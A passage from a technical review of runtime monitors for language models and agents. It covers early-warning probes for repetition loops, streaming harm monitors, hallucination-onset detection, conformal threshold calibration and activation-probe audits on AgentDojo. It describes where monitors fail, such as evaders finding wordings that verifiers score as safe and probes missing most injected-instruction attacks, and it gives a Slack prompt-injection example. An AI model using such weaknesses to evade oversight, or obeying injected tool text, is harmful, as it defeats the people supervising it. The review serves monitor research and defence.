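| A | token 600 | 200 tokens early | 1 |
| B | token 810 | 10 tokens late | 1 |
| C | token 4,096 | 3,296 tokens late | 1 |

Only monitor A leaves time to prevent the loop. Monitor C behaves like the rule that flags a response only at the last permitted token. In the real test, that rule never warned, yet it had the highest AUROC of any monitor on Llama and Mistral.

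De Negri and colleagues showed the same thing by altering the scores of a real probe in two ways that left its AUROC at 0.9998. At a 1% budget, the probe's early-warning rate was originally 24%. Shuffling the token scores within each response raised the rate to 96%, because high scores from inside the loop now appeared near the start. Keeping only the highest score in each response instead lowered the rate to 1%.

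AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing a probe. Across 27 ways of training a probe for Apertus, the ranking by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with the ranking by warning coverage on test data (a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). Ranking by warning coverage on validation data instead raised the correlation to 0.94. Calculating AUROC over single tokens wouldn't solve this, because a loop that runs for thousands of tokens contributes far more tokens after it starts than just before.

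Hospitals have had the same problem predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used model from the software company Epic on 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model updates a patient's risk score every 20 minutes, and the researchers used the highest score from each stay. With all scores up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment. At the hospital's alert threshold, detection fell from 79% to 20% and precision from 16% to 5%, about the same as the base rate. Performance probably fell because the model relied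 partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, although the earlier scores were also based on less data. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients.

### Unfamiliar prompts and long responses

Two of the seven prompt sources, programming contests and medical questions, appeared only in the final test, so the thresholds came from the other five. On the two new sources, the frozen probe raised false alarms on only 0.3% of healthy responses instead of 5%, but its early-warning rate fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The median alarm was now late on all three models.

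These rates are close to those for familiar prompts at the 1% budget, so the fall may be due more to a threshold that was too strict for the new prompts than to a weaker signal. Recalibrating the threshold on the new prompts might recover some of the lost warnings. The evidence for Apertus is thin because it produced only 24 loops on the new sources.

Averages over sources can also hide large differences between them. On Llama, an adapted probe warned before 95% of the flagged loops in programming problems but only 2% of those in medical questions. A developer who had tested it only on programming problems would have greatly overestimated how often it warns before loops in medical questions.

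The probes may also partly measure how long the response has become. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after most healthy responses have already ended, so length alone is a sign of looping. De Negri and colleagues found that the probes also flagged more tokens in healthy responses as the responses grew longer. On Apertus, the adapted probes flagged looping responses well before the loop began more often than they flagged healthy ones at any of the first 2,048 positions, which suggests that they used more than length. On Llama, the probes flagged long healthy responses as often as looping ones.

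A useful control would be an alarm that goes off when a response reaches a set length, chosen so that 5% of healthy responses get that far. If this alarm warned as often as the probe, the activations would have added nothing. The study's length rule fires only at the 4,096-token limit, so it can't show whether they do.

### Monitors that stop harmful text

Services often display a response while the model is still writing it. A streaming monitor checks this partial text and can stop the response midway. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built one and created FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses, to train it.

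FineHarm labels single words, but no person marked where the harm begins. A language model classified each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and function words such as prepositions as harmless. They had tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing word probabilities between a safety-trained model and an uncensored one, but found the results unreasonable. Their rule takes little compute, but it can label a harmless noun as harmful because it appears in a harmful sentence.

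The monitor gives every token a probability of being harmful. During training it also judges the finished response, and a penalty links the two judgements:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{response}} + c_{\text{response}}\, c_{\text{token}}\right)$$

Here $c_{\text{response}}$ is the probability that the whole response is harmful, and $c_{\text{token}}$ is the highest probability given to any token. If the monitor is certain that the response is harmful but its highest token probability is 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. If that probability is 0.9, the penalty is 0.1. Training with this penalty encourages the monitor to use early hints of whether the response will be harmful.

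In use, the monitor stops a response after flagging $k$ tokens. When Li and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, but missed detections also rose, from about 1% to 9%. A higher $k$ also lets the model write more harmful words before the monitor stops it.

With $k$ chosen on validation data, the largest version missed 2.8% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless ones. A classifier of the same size, trained on finished responses and then applied to partial ones, raised false alarms on 37%, so training on partial text clearly helps. But about 44% of the responses in FineHarm are harmful. If only one in 1,000 were, about 4% of the better monitor's alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

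On average, the monitor stopped a harmful response after reading 18% of it. This average doesn't show whether the harm had already begun. In a 500-token response, an alarm at 18% comes at token 90, which is 80 tokens late if the harm begins at token 10 and 110 tokens early if it begins at token 200. Harmful words in FineHarm appear about equally often in all parts of a response, so many of the alarms probably came after the harm began.

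### Forecasting where the text is going

A monitor could instead estimate how the response is likely to continue. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, did this with a monitor called StreamGuard. For each partial response in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and a safety classifier scored the 16 results. The average became the score that StreamGuard had to predict:

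$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} \text{harm}\left(\text{prompt},\ \text{text so far} + \text{continuation}_m\right)$$

A response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most of its continuations would, so it gets a high score. A response that begins "The" gets a low score, even if the original response turned out to be harmful. Once trained, StreamGuard predicts the score without generating any continuations.

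Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe responses. It raised the alarm on time for 92.6% of them and late for 2.5%, and missed the other 4.9%. "On time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The benchmark marks whole sentences, which tend to open with neutral words, so the exact onset is unknown. The on-time figure therefore combines early warnings with detections made partway through the unsafe sentence.

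Qwen3Guard-Stream, tested on the same benchmark, is trained to recognise when a response has already become unsafe. It raised the alarm on time for 89.9% of the responses, raised it late for 2.2% and missed 7.9%. Among the responses each monitor caught, the alarm was on time for 97.4% with StreamGuard and 97.6% with Qwen3Guard-Stream. StreamGuard's forecasting caught more unsafe responses, but by this measure it did not catch them sooner.

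In a test with only unsafe responses, a monitor that flagged every response after two tokens would almost always be on time. Kavumba and colleagues therefore also measured false alarms on harmless responses that share many words with unsafe requests. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of these, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%. Here too, earlier action came with more false alarms. Training StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average raised on-time alarms to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%.

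### How fast a monitor can react to an invented claim

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studied a different failure, hallucination, in which a model makes claims that its source material doesn't support. It measured the delay between the marked start of a hallucination and its detection. Human annotators had marked at least one hallucination in 943 of the 2,700 test responses.

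The analysis borrows from quality control, where an engineer wants to know as soon as possible that a machine has started producing faulty parts. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of evidence:

$$e_t = \ln p_{\text{hallucinated}}(x_t) - \ln p_{\text{faithful}}(x_t), \qquad E_t = \max(E_{t-1} + e_t,\ 0)$$

Here $x_t$ is the set of measurements for token $t$, and the two functions $p$ are the probability densities of these measurements in hallucinated and in faithful text. The evidence from one token is $e_t$, and $E_t$ is the running total. Evidence of hallucination raises the total and evidence against it lowers the total, which never falls below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If each hallucinated token adds $D$ units of evidence on average, and the monitor is allowed one false alarm per $\gamma$ faithful tokens, the shortest possible average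 delay is roughly $\ln\gamma / D$. Itkin estimated $D$ at 3.5, so with $\gamma$ at 100 this delay is about 1.3 tokens.

Real monitors were far slower. The best ones, small neural networks that carry information from token to token, caught fewer than a third of hallucination onsets and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. The average delay including misses was 56 to 66 tokens. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm often came after the passage had ended.

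The false-alarm rate is also high. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens is more than one per response on average. Itkin calculates that the rate would have to be near 1 in 10,000 tokens for only 1% of faithful responses to raise an alarm. The monitors would presumably catch even fewer onsets at that rate.

The 1.3-token minimum is uncertain because it rests on the assumption that each of the 33 measurements follows a bell curve independently of the others. A CUSUM monitor built on the same assumption took 41 tokens. The formula is also exact only when false alarms are extremely rare. But most of the gap seems to come from the scores, since the learned score used less than a quarter of the evidence the measurements were estimated to contain.

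This framework can't show whether early warning is possible. It assumes that text before the onset looks like any other faithful text, so it counts an alarm before the onset as an error. The probes on Apertus and Llama suggest that this assumption fails for repetition loops. Finding out whether it also fails for hallucinations would require a test that gives credit for early alarms.

### From loops to harmful text

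None of these experiments shows that the repetition result carries over to harmful content. De Negri and colleagues say PREWARN could be applied to harmful content but leave that to future work. One reason to expect a different result is that harmful content can begin much earlier in a response. Half of the Apertus loops began after token 820, which gave the probe hundreds of tokens to read first. In the benchmark Kavumba and colleagues used, the first unsafe sentence was the opening sentence of the response in 91% of cases. In those cases, a monitor has only the prompt and a few words to read, so its forecast has much the same weaknesses as one made before the first token.

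Early warning is more plausible when a response starts out harmless and turns harmful later. One response in FineHarm starts with an explanation that poaching is illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide. Li and colleagues found that their monitor focused on such turning points. A proper test would need many responses of this kind, in which people have marked where the harm begins. It would also need harmless responses to similar prompts to set the false-alarm budget.

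An operator can still prevent harm with a late alarm if nobody has read the text yet. A service that releases a response one sentence at a time can withhold the first unsafe sentence if the alarm comes before that sentence ends. StreamGuard's on-time rate measures how often the alarm comes that early. At its false-alarm rate, stopping every flagged response would cut off about 45 of every 1,000 harmless responses of the difficult kind in the test. Holding back the next sentence for a second check would only make those users wait briefly.

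## Choosing an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee

De Negri and colleagues chose the thresholds for their loop probes by counting errors on validation data. Later responses will differ from the validation data by chance, so a threshold chosen this way will often cause more false alarms than allowed. Schirmer and colleagues apply two methods that leave a margin for this variation. They also test whether a very simple monitor with a threshold set by these methods can perform comparably to a more elaborate one.

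### One score and one threshold

In their monitor, a verifier scores the output after every step, which may be a token, a line of a solution or a chatbot's turn in a conversation. A high score means the output looks safe, so the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold $\lambda$. The operator can then stop the response, send it to a stronger verifier or call a person.

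With $s_t$ for the score at step $t$, the two error rates are

$$R_{\text{false}}(\lambda) = P(s_t < \lambda \text{ at some step} \mid \text{the response is safe})$$

$$R_{\text{miss}}(\lambda) = P(s_t \ge \lambda \text{ at every step} \mid \text{the response is unsafe})$$

The false alarm and miss rates at a given threshold depend only on the lowest score in each response. Suppose that four safe responses have lowest scores of 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and four unsafe ones have 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.32 gives no false alarms and misses two unsafe responses. At 0.55 there is one error of each kind, and at 0.75 there are two false alarms and no misses. Raising the threshold can only add alarms, so it can never reduce false alarms or increase misses. To lower both rates at once, the developer needs a better verifier.

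Calibrating on the lowest score of each response also accounts for the extra chances that a long response has to raise a false alarm.

Even if a verifier's scores are accurate probabilities, a developer still needs to calibrate the alarm threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, scaled up here to 20,000 responses. The verifier gives 19,800 responses a 0.5% chance of being correct and the other 200 a 50% chance. Because the scores are accurate, 99 responses in the first group and 100 in the second are correct. A rule that flags every response with less than a 1% chance of being correct therefore flags 99 of the 199 correct responses, a false-alarm rate of about 50% rather than 1%.

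### A limit that holds on average

Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, adds a small correction to the count of errors. Let $n$ be the number of safe calibration responses, $k$ the number of them that raise an alarm at a given threshold, and $\varepsilon$ the false-alarm limit. The developer takes the highest threshold for which

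$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

With 99 safe responses and a 5% limit, the rule allows four false alarms, because (4+1)/(99+1) is exactly 5%. A fifth would raise that to 6%. The developer therefore sorts the 99 lowest scores, one from each response, and sets the threshold at the fifth from the bottom.

This works because of the exchangeability argument from the first section. A new safe response raises an alarm only if its lowest score is among the five lowest of the hundred, which has a probability of 5%. Adding 1 to the numerator counts the new response as a false alarm in advance, which is the worst case.

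The method also works for errors that come in degrees. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the average share of a growth in the gut that an image model failed to mark. The method only requires that the error move in one direction as the threshold rises. The total loss from false alarms and misses can move in either direction, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. The proof fails for such errors, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the average error comes close to its maximum whatever the limit. A developer can therefore use the method to cap one kind of error, but not directly to find the threshold with the lowest total loss.

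### A limit that holds for most calibration sets

The 5% limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. If no two scores tie, about 44% of sets with 99 safe responses produce a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 5%, and nearly one in ten produce a rate above 8%. The average is still 5% because other sets produce rates below 5%.

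Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, describe a stricter alternative. For each possible threshold, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound, a value that the true error rate probably doesn't exceed. The developer then takes the highest threshold whose bound is within the limit. The result satisfies

$$P\left(R_{\text{false}}(\hat\lambda) \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

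where $\hat\lambda$ is the chosen threshold and $\delta$ is a probability that the developer also chooses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains $\delta$ as the chance of drawing a bad calibration set.

Take $\delta$ as 5%. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, then 99 safe responses would raise at most one alarm with a probability of 3.9%, and at most two with a probability of 12.2%. Seeing one alarm is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower, but seeing two is not. The rule allows one false alarm where conformal risk control allows four. More data narrow the gap:

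| Safe calibration responses | False alarms allowed for a 5% limit on average | False alarms allowed for a 5% limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 999 | 49 | 38 |

With fewer than 59 safe responses, no threshold qualifies and the monitor can never raise an alarm.

The extra confidence requires a lower threshold, which also catches fewer unsafe responses. Some of this loss is avoidable. For yes-or-no errors such as false alarms, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact calculation used above. Schirmer and colleagues instead used an approximation called the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which would allow no false alarms among the 99. Their high-confidence monitor was therefore stricter than its guarantee required.

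The stricter rule suits a developer who calibrates once and for whom exceeding the limit would have serious consequences. A developer who recalibrates every week on fresh data has more reason to accept a guarantee that holds only on average, because weeks above the limit and weeks below it tend to cancel out over the year.

### Limiting missed detections

Either method can limit missed detections instead. The developer counts misses among n labelled unsafe responses and takes the lowest threshold that passes. Even if the monitor misses none of them, keeping the average miss rate at or below 5% requires 1/(n+1) to be at most 5%, so the developer needs at least 19 unsafe responses. Keeping the miss rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 responses.

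Harmful responses are harder to collect than wrong answers to mathematics problems. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would have to label about 190,000 randomly chosen responses to find 19. Paying people to provoke harmful responses is quicker, but those responses may be easier or harder for the monitor to detect than the ones in real traffic, and then the guarantee no longer applies. *OSCS*, a method for filtering malicious prompts, is designed to avoid this problem by modelling the scores of existing detectors without using any known malicious examples.

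When Schirmer and colleagues set a limit on missed detections for mathematics problems, the monitors stayed within it. Strict limits led to many false alarms, as expected from the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms.

An operator who wants to limit both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can send uncertain cases to a trusted checker. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a system that does this with two thresholds. It accepts responses that score above the upper threshold, rejects those that score at or below the lower one, and sends the rest to the checker, which is expensive. It also sends the checker a random sample of the clear cases and uses the answers to adjust its thresholds. The operator no longer has to meet both error limits with a single threshold. However, if the verifier that scores the responses is weak,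 many will fall between the thresholds, and the operator pays for each check.

### Adding up evidence from earlier steps

A single threshold considers each score by itself. Scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35 would never raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.3, even if such a steady decline were typical of failing responses. Sadhuka and colleagues designed their monitor, e-valuator, to use the whole history. After each step it computes

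$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability density of the scores so far among responses that fail, and the denominator is their density among responses that succeed. $M$ starts at 1. In a response that will succeed, $M$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Raising an alarm when $M_t \ge 1/\varepsilon$ therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\varepsilon$ for responses of any length.

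Nobody knows the true densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a small classifier for each step to estimate $g_t$, the probability of success given the scores so far. With $\pi$ for the overall share of responses that succeed, the estimate is

$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 90% of responses succeed and the classifier estimates a 30% chance of failure, $\hat M_t$ is (0.3/0.7) × 9, or about 3.9. The scores are evidence of failure even though success is still more likely. The estimated chance of failure would have to reach 69% to trigger an alarm at a 5% limit.

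An estimated ratio may not behave like a fair bet, and then the $1/\varepsilon$ threshold can allow too many false alarms. A second version of e-valuator sets its threshold on calibration data. It takes the highest $\hat M_t$ from each successful calibration response and applies the exact calculation that allowed one false alarm in 99. This gives the same kind of guarantee as the high-confidence monitor with a single threshold, even if the estimate is poor. But e-valuator needs more data, because it has to use some of the calibration responses to train the classifiers.

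Schirmer and colleagues write that e-valuator can't limit missed detections. Sadhuka and colleagues say that it can, if the user swaps the roles of success and failure. But the swapped test would give no early alarm, because it would wait for evidence that a response will succeed and flag the remaining responses only when they ended.

### Tests on mathematics and harmful conversations

Schirmer and colleagues compared the monitors on three kinds of text. In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B solved problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and got 90% and 26% right, respectively. A verifier from Alibaba graded each step of their solutions. The second test used FineHarm, and the verifier was a version of the streaming monitor that Li and colleagues had trained on that dataset. The third used Anthropic's red-teaming data, conversations in which people tried to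 get a model to produce harmful text and then rated their success. Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article on the work, gives approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The single threshold in the table comes from conformal risk control. The last two columns show how much of the response or conversation had passed, on average, before the alarm.

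| Test | Failures caught, single threshold | Failures caught, e-valuator | Alarm after, single threshold | Alarm after, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

All the monitors kept to their false-alarm limits except the version of e-valuator with the $1/\varepsilon$ threshold, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. This version caught the most wrong solutions at strict limits, but with more false alarms than allowed. In Sadhuka and colleagues' own tests, a randomised variant of this threshold had also exceeded its limit, on four of six datasets.

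On the red-teaming data, e-valuator caught far more failures than the single threshold, but its alarms came much later on average. Each average covers only the failures that the monitor caught, so e-valuator's could be later even if it was no slower on the failures that both caught. As an extreme case, suppose it caught the same 32% of failures as the single threshold, just as early, and another 22% near the very end of the conversation. Its average would then be about 55%, as in the table. On Claude's solutions, the two monitors caught nearly the same number of failures, so the number caught can't explain the gap between 40% and 49%.

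Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiments. With a 30% limit on false alarms for MATH problems, e-valuator halted failing solutions after 5.5 steps on average, while every other method took at least 6.8. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, it caught 78% of failures at a 40% limit, compared with 36% for a single threshold with the same kind of guarantee. But the single threshold raised false alarms on only 12% of successful runs, far below its limit, while e-valuator raised them on 31%. Some of the gap in detection is therefore due to the single threshold being stricter than necessary.

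The quality of the verifier may explain much of the disagreement. The verifiers that Sadhuka and colleagues used had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. When a single score carries so little information, the history can add a lot. FineHarm's verifier, by contrast, was trained on the same kind of data, and the history added nothing. The red-teaming results also fit this pattern, since Llama Guard had no special training for those conversations.

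These delays are not lead times, because Schirmer and colleagues labelled whole responses as safe or unsafe and did not use the position where the failure began.

They also tried a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the probability that Mistral gave to each token it wrote. They scored each step by the log-probability of its least likely token. At a limit of about 30%, this signal caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the separate verifier. A monitor that flagged 30% of solutions at random would catch 30% of the wrong ones, so the model's uncertainty contained some information, but not much. An unlikely token can be an unusual word in a correct step, and a model can also give high probability to every token in a mistaken step.

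### What a limit of 20% means for the operator

A 20% limit on false alarms affects the two models that solved mathematics problems very differently. Out of 1,000 solutions by Claude, about 100 are wrong. The single threshold catches 75 of them and may also flag 180 of the 900 correct ones, so only 29% of its alarms would be right. Out of 1,000 solutions by Mistral, 740 are wrong. The monitor catches about 592 of them and may flag 52 of the 260 correct ones, so 92% of its alarms would be right. Stopping every flagged solution could make sense for Mistral. For Claude, it could block 180 correct solutions to stop 75 wrong ones, while sending the flagged solutions to a second verifier would only take some computing.

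On MATH problems, Sadhuka and colleagues used e-valuator to stop solutions that seemed likely to fail. This saved 16% of the tokens but reduced the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%.

In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful responses in a million, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% would meet a 5% limit, but its precision would be at most 0.2%.

### Where the guarantee stops

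A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms, so such a limit doesn't ensure that the monitor detects anything. On the red-teaming data, the single threshold caught 32% of failures at a 20% false-alarm limit, compared with 20% for random flagging. Llama Guard's detection rate stayed below 80% with every method, although all of them kept to their false-alarm limits. Calibration can choose the best point on a verifier's trade-off between detection and false alarms, but it can't improve that trade-off.

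The guarantee also depends on later traffic resembling the calibration data. Suppose a tenth of a service's safe responses come from a new kind of request, such as summaries of long legal contracts, and the monitor flags all of them. If the rate on the other nine tenths is still 5%, the overall false-alarm rate rises to 14.5%. In principle, the developer can correct for a change in prompts by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works when the weights are exact and the same prompt and response would still get the same label. Estimating the weights is harder, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports that the estimation failed for three of four safety classifiers with no sign that anything was wrong. Compressing the classifiers' representation of the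 text to 32 numbers recovered part of the loss.

After release, the operator can at least check whether the distribution of the scores behind a guarantee changes, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. A monitor of this type in Leong's tests detected 87% of the changes, after about 40 steps on average, but those changes were large because most replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. Leong also points out that the test measured changes in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. A new group of customers can change the scores without reducing accuracy.

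People who try to evade the monitor can increase missed detections without breaking a false-alarm limit, because that limit covers only safe responses. A limit on missed detections would fail, because attackers look for wordings that the verifier scores as safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to the worst case over a set of changes, but the developer has to define the set in advance. Developers can do this for small changes to an image's pixels, but they can't list every way to reword a request.

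Finally, the limit applies to the average over all users. Suppose 95% of safe responses are in English, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the other 5% are in Welsh, with a rate of 43%. The overall rate is 5%, so the monitor meets its limit while interrupting almost half of the safe responses in Welsh. The developer can set a separate threshold for each language, or use whichever of those thresholds raises the fewest alarms for everyone, which would reduce detection in English as well. Both options need labelled responses in every language. A 5% limit on missed detections in Welsh would require at least 19 harmful Welsh responses. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, finding them again means labelling about 190,000 responses.

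## Agent monitors that rank well but fail as alarms

Schirmer and colleagues counted at most one false alarm per response, however many steps the verifier scored. What to count is less obvious for agents. An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and its operator may let it try again after a failure, so a monitor can check the same piece of work many times. A single false alarm can stop the task or take up a reviewer's time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited activation probes in four settings to see whether probes that rank cases well also work as alarms that an operator could tolerate.

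### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks a safe task $n$ times, and each check has a probability $p$ of raising a false alarm, independently of the others. The probability that no check raises one is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, the monitor flags 23% of safe tasks over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over 20. If one task in 100 is harmful and the monitor detects 95% of those, precision falls from 16% at a false-alarm rate of 5% per task to 2.3% at 40% per task.

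Checks on the same task are rarely independent, because each one reads mostly the same history. If each check falsely flags 5% of safe tasks, ten checks could flag anywhere from 5% of safe tasks, if the same ones set off every check, to 50%, if none sets off more than one. Testing more single checks doesn't narrow that range.

The developer therefore has to calibrate the threshold on the highest, most suspicious score from each safe task, as Schirmer and colleagues did for responses. The new threshold will usually be higher, so the monitor will also miss more harmful tasks. With ten independent checks per task, for example, limiting false alarms to 5% of safe tasks allows a false alarm rate of only about 0.5% per check.

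*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that help with machine maintenance. The monitor was meant to flag an average of at most 5% of the time windows from a machine that gave no reason for an alarm. With a threshold set on single windows, it flagged 9.8% in simulations where machines ran until they failed. With a threshold set on whole machine histories, it flagged an average of between 2.1% and 3.4%, as long as the calibration machines resembled the later ones.

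### How many safe tasks a threshold needs

Counting by task leaves the developer with far fewer calibration cases. To find the minimum, consider the strictest threshold that the data can supply, which is the highest score among $m$ safe tasks. Let $t$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all safe tasks exceed. The chosen threshold allows too many false alarms only if all $m$ calibration tasks happened to score below $t$. For independent tasks, the probability of that is $(1-\alpha)^m$. A developer who accepts a probability $\delta$ of such bad luck needs

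$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the fraction is 58.4, which explains the minimum of 59 in the previous section. Stricter limits need many more tasks:

| False-alarm limit per task | Safe tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ten attempts at the same task count as one task toward the minimum, because they are not independent. With only the minimum number of tasks, the threshold must be above every safe score in the calibration set, and few harmful tasks may score that high.

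Agent benchmarks are small by this measure. Gao split 583 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, among training, calibration and testing. Even if all 583 had been safe and available for calibration, they would have been too few to support a limit of 0.1%.

### What a claim about a monitor has to specify

Gao argues that a claim about a monitor has no definite meaning until eight fields are specified. The last column shows how they apply to AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that a tool returns. For example, an agent asked to summarise a Slack channel might find a message telling it to send files to a stranger.

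| Field | What the developer has to state | AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event that the monitor predicts | The agent carries out the hidden instruction |
| Observability | What a rival monitor without activations may read | Everything the agent has read so far |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same and must stay on one side of the split between training and test data | Cases that share a user task |
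| Timing | When the monitor reads its score | The agent's first step after it reads the hidden instruction |
| Unit | The thing on which one alarm is counted | One case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The rival monitor, with its data and computing | A text classifier combined with forecasts from a larger model |
| Calibration | The cases and the rule that set the threshold | 100 separate cases with at least one safe attempt |
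| Cost | Computing, delay, review work and losses from intervening | Review and intervention costs unknown |

The choice of comparator matters because a model computes its activations from text that another monitor can also read. An ideal reader of that text would do at least as well as the probe. A probe that beats a particular text classifier has detected something the classifier missed, but that information may still be in the text.

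The evidence can support one of three claims. *Representation accessibility* means that a probe ranks new cases well, so the activations contain usable information about the target. *Restricted predictive value* means that activations also predict the target better than the comparator does at the same moment, by more than chance would explain. *Alarm-policy validity* requires a threshold fixed in advance on separate cases, enough harmful cases in the test, and a false-alarm rate that stays within the limit on that test. The monitor must also detect a minimum share of the harmful cases, which Gao set at 80%. A high AUROC on new cases supports only the first claim. None of the three claims covers whether acting on the alarms does any good.

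### Results in the four settings

Two of the settings don't involve agents. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor has to recognise high-stakes requests. In LASR, it has to forecast whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before the model writes its first token. Neither a high-stakes request nor a refusal is a harmful output, so these results only show how well a monitor with a good ranking performs at a strict threshold.

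The AgentDojo test used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. An alarm in this test is an early warning because the agent has read the hidden instruction but has not yet acted on it. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in a browser on SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. Before each action, the monitor predicts whether the task will fail.

The table gives results for monitors that combine activations with the text-based comparator. Gao set the limits on the calibration data, with 95% confidence.

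| Setting | AUROC | Detected at the 5% limit | Actual false alarms | Detected at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but missed more than a third of the high-stakes requests at the 5% limit. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that produce more false alarms than any operator could accept. Suppose 97 of 100 safe cases score below every unsafe case, and the other three score above every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.97, but an operator who tolerates at most two false alarms has to set the threshold above all the unsafe scores, so the monitor detects none of the unsafe cases.

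On AgentDojo, a secondary probe that averaged the activations over the agent's whole input also had a high AUROC, 0.922, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while detections were counted by case. Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 across cases and caught two of the 38. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as 18%, which would still leave most attacks undetected.

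A small increase in AUROC can also accompany a large increase in detection. On Models Under Pressure, the text-based comparator alone had an AUROC of 0.940 and detected 38% of the high-stakes requests at the 5% limit. Adding activations increased the AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised detection to 64%.

A monitor's AUROC can fall while its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm limit rises. For LASR, Gao trained a probe specifically for false-alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This result is tentative because Gao had already seen the test results. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

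By Gao's criteria, activations showed restricted predictive value in Models Under Pressure and LASR, but only representation accessibility in the two agent settings. No monitor reached alarm-policy validity. Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general, and four hand-picked settings could not support that conclusion. The audit also has a single author, and its agent tests used activations from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models might give clearer signals.

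### Why one attempt differs from ten

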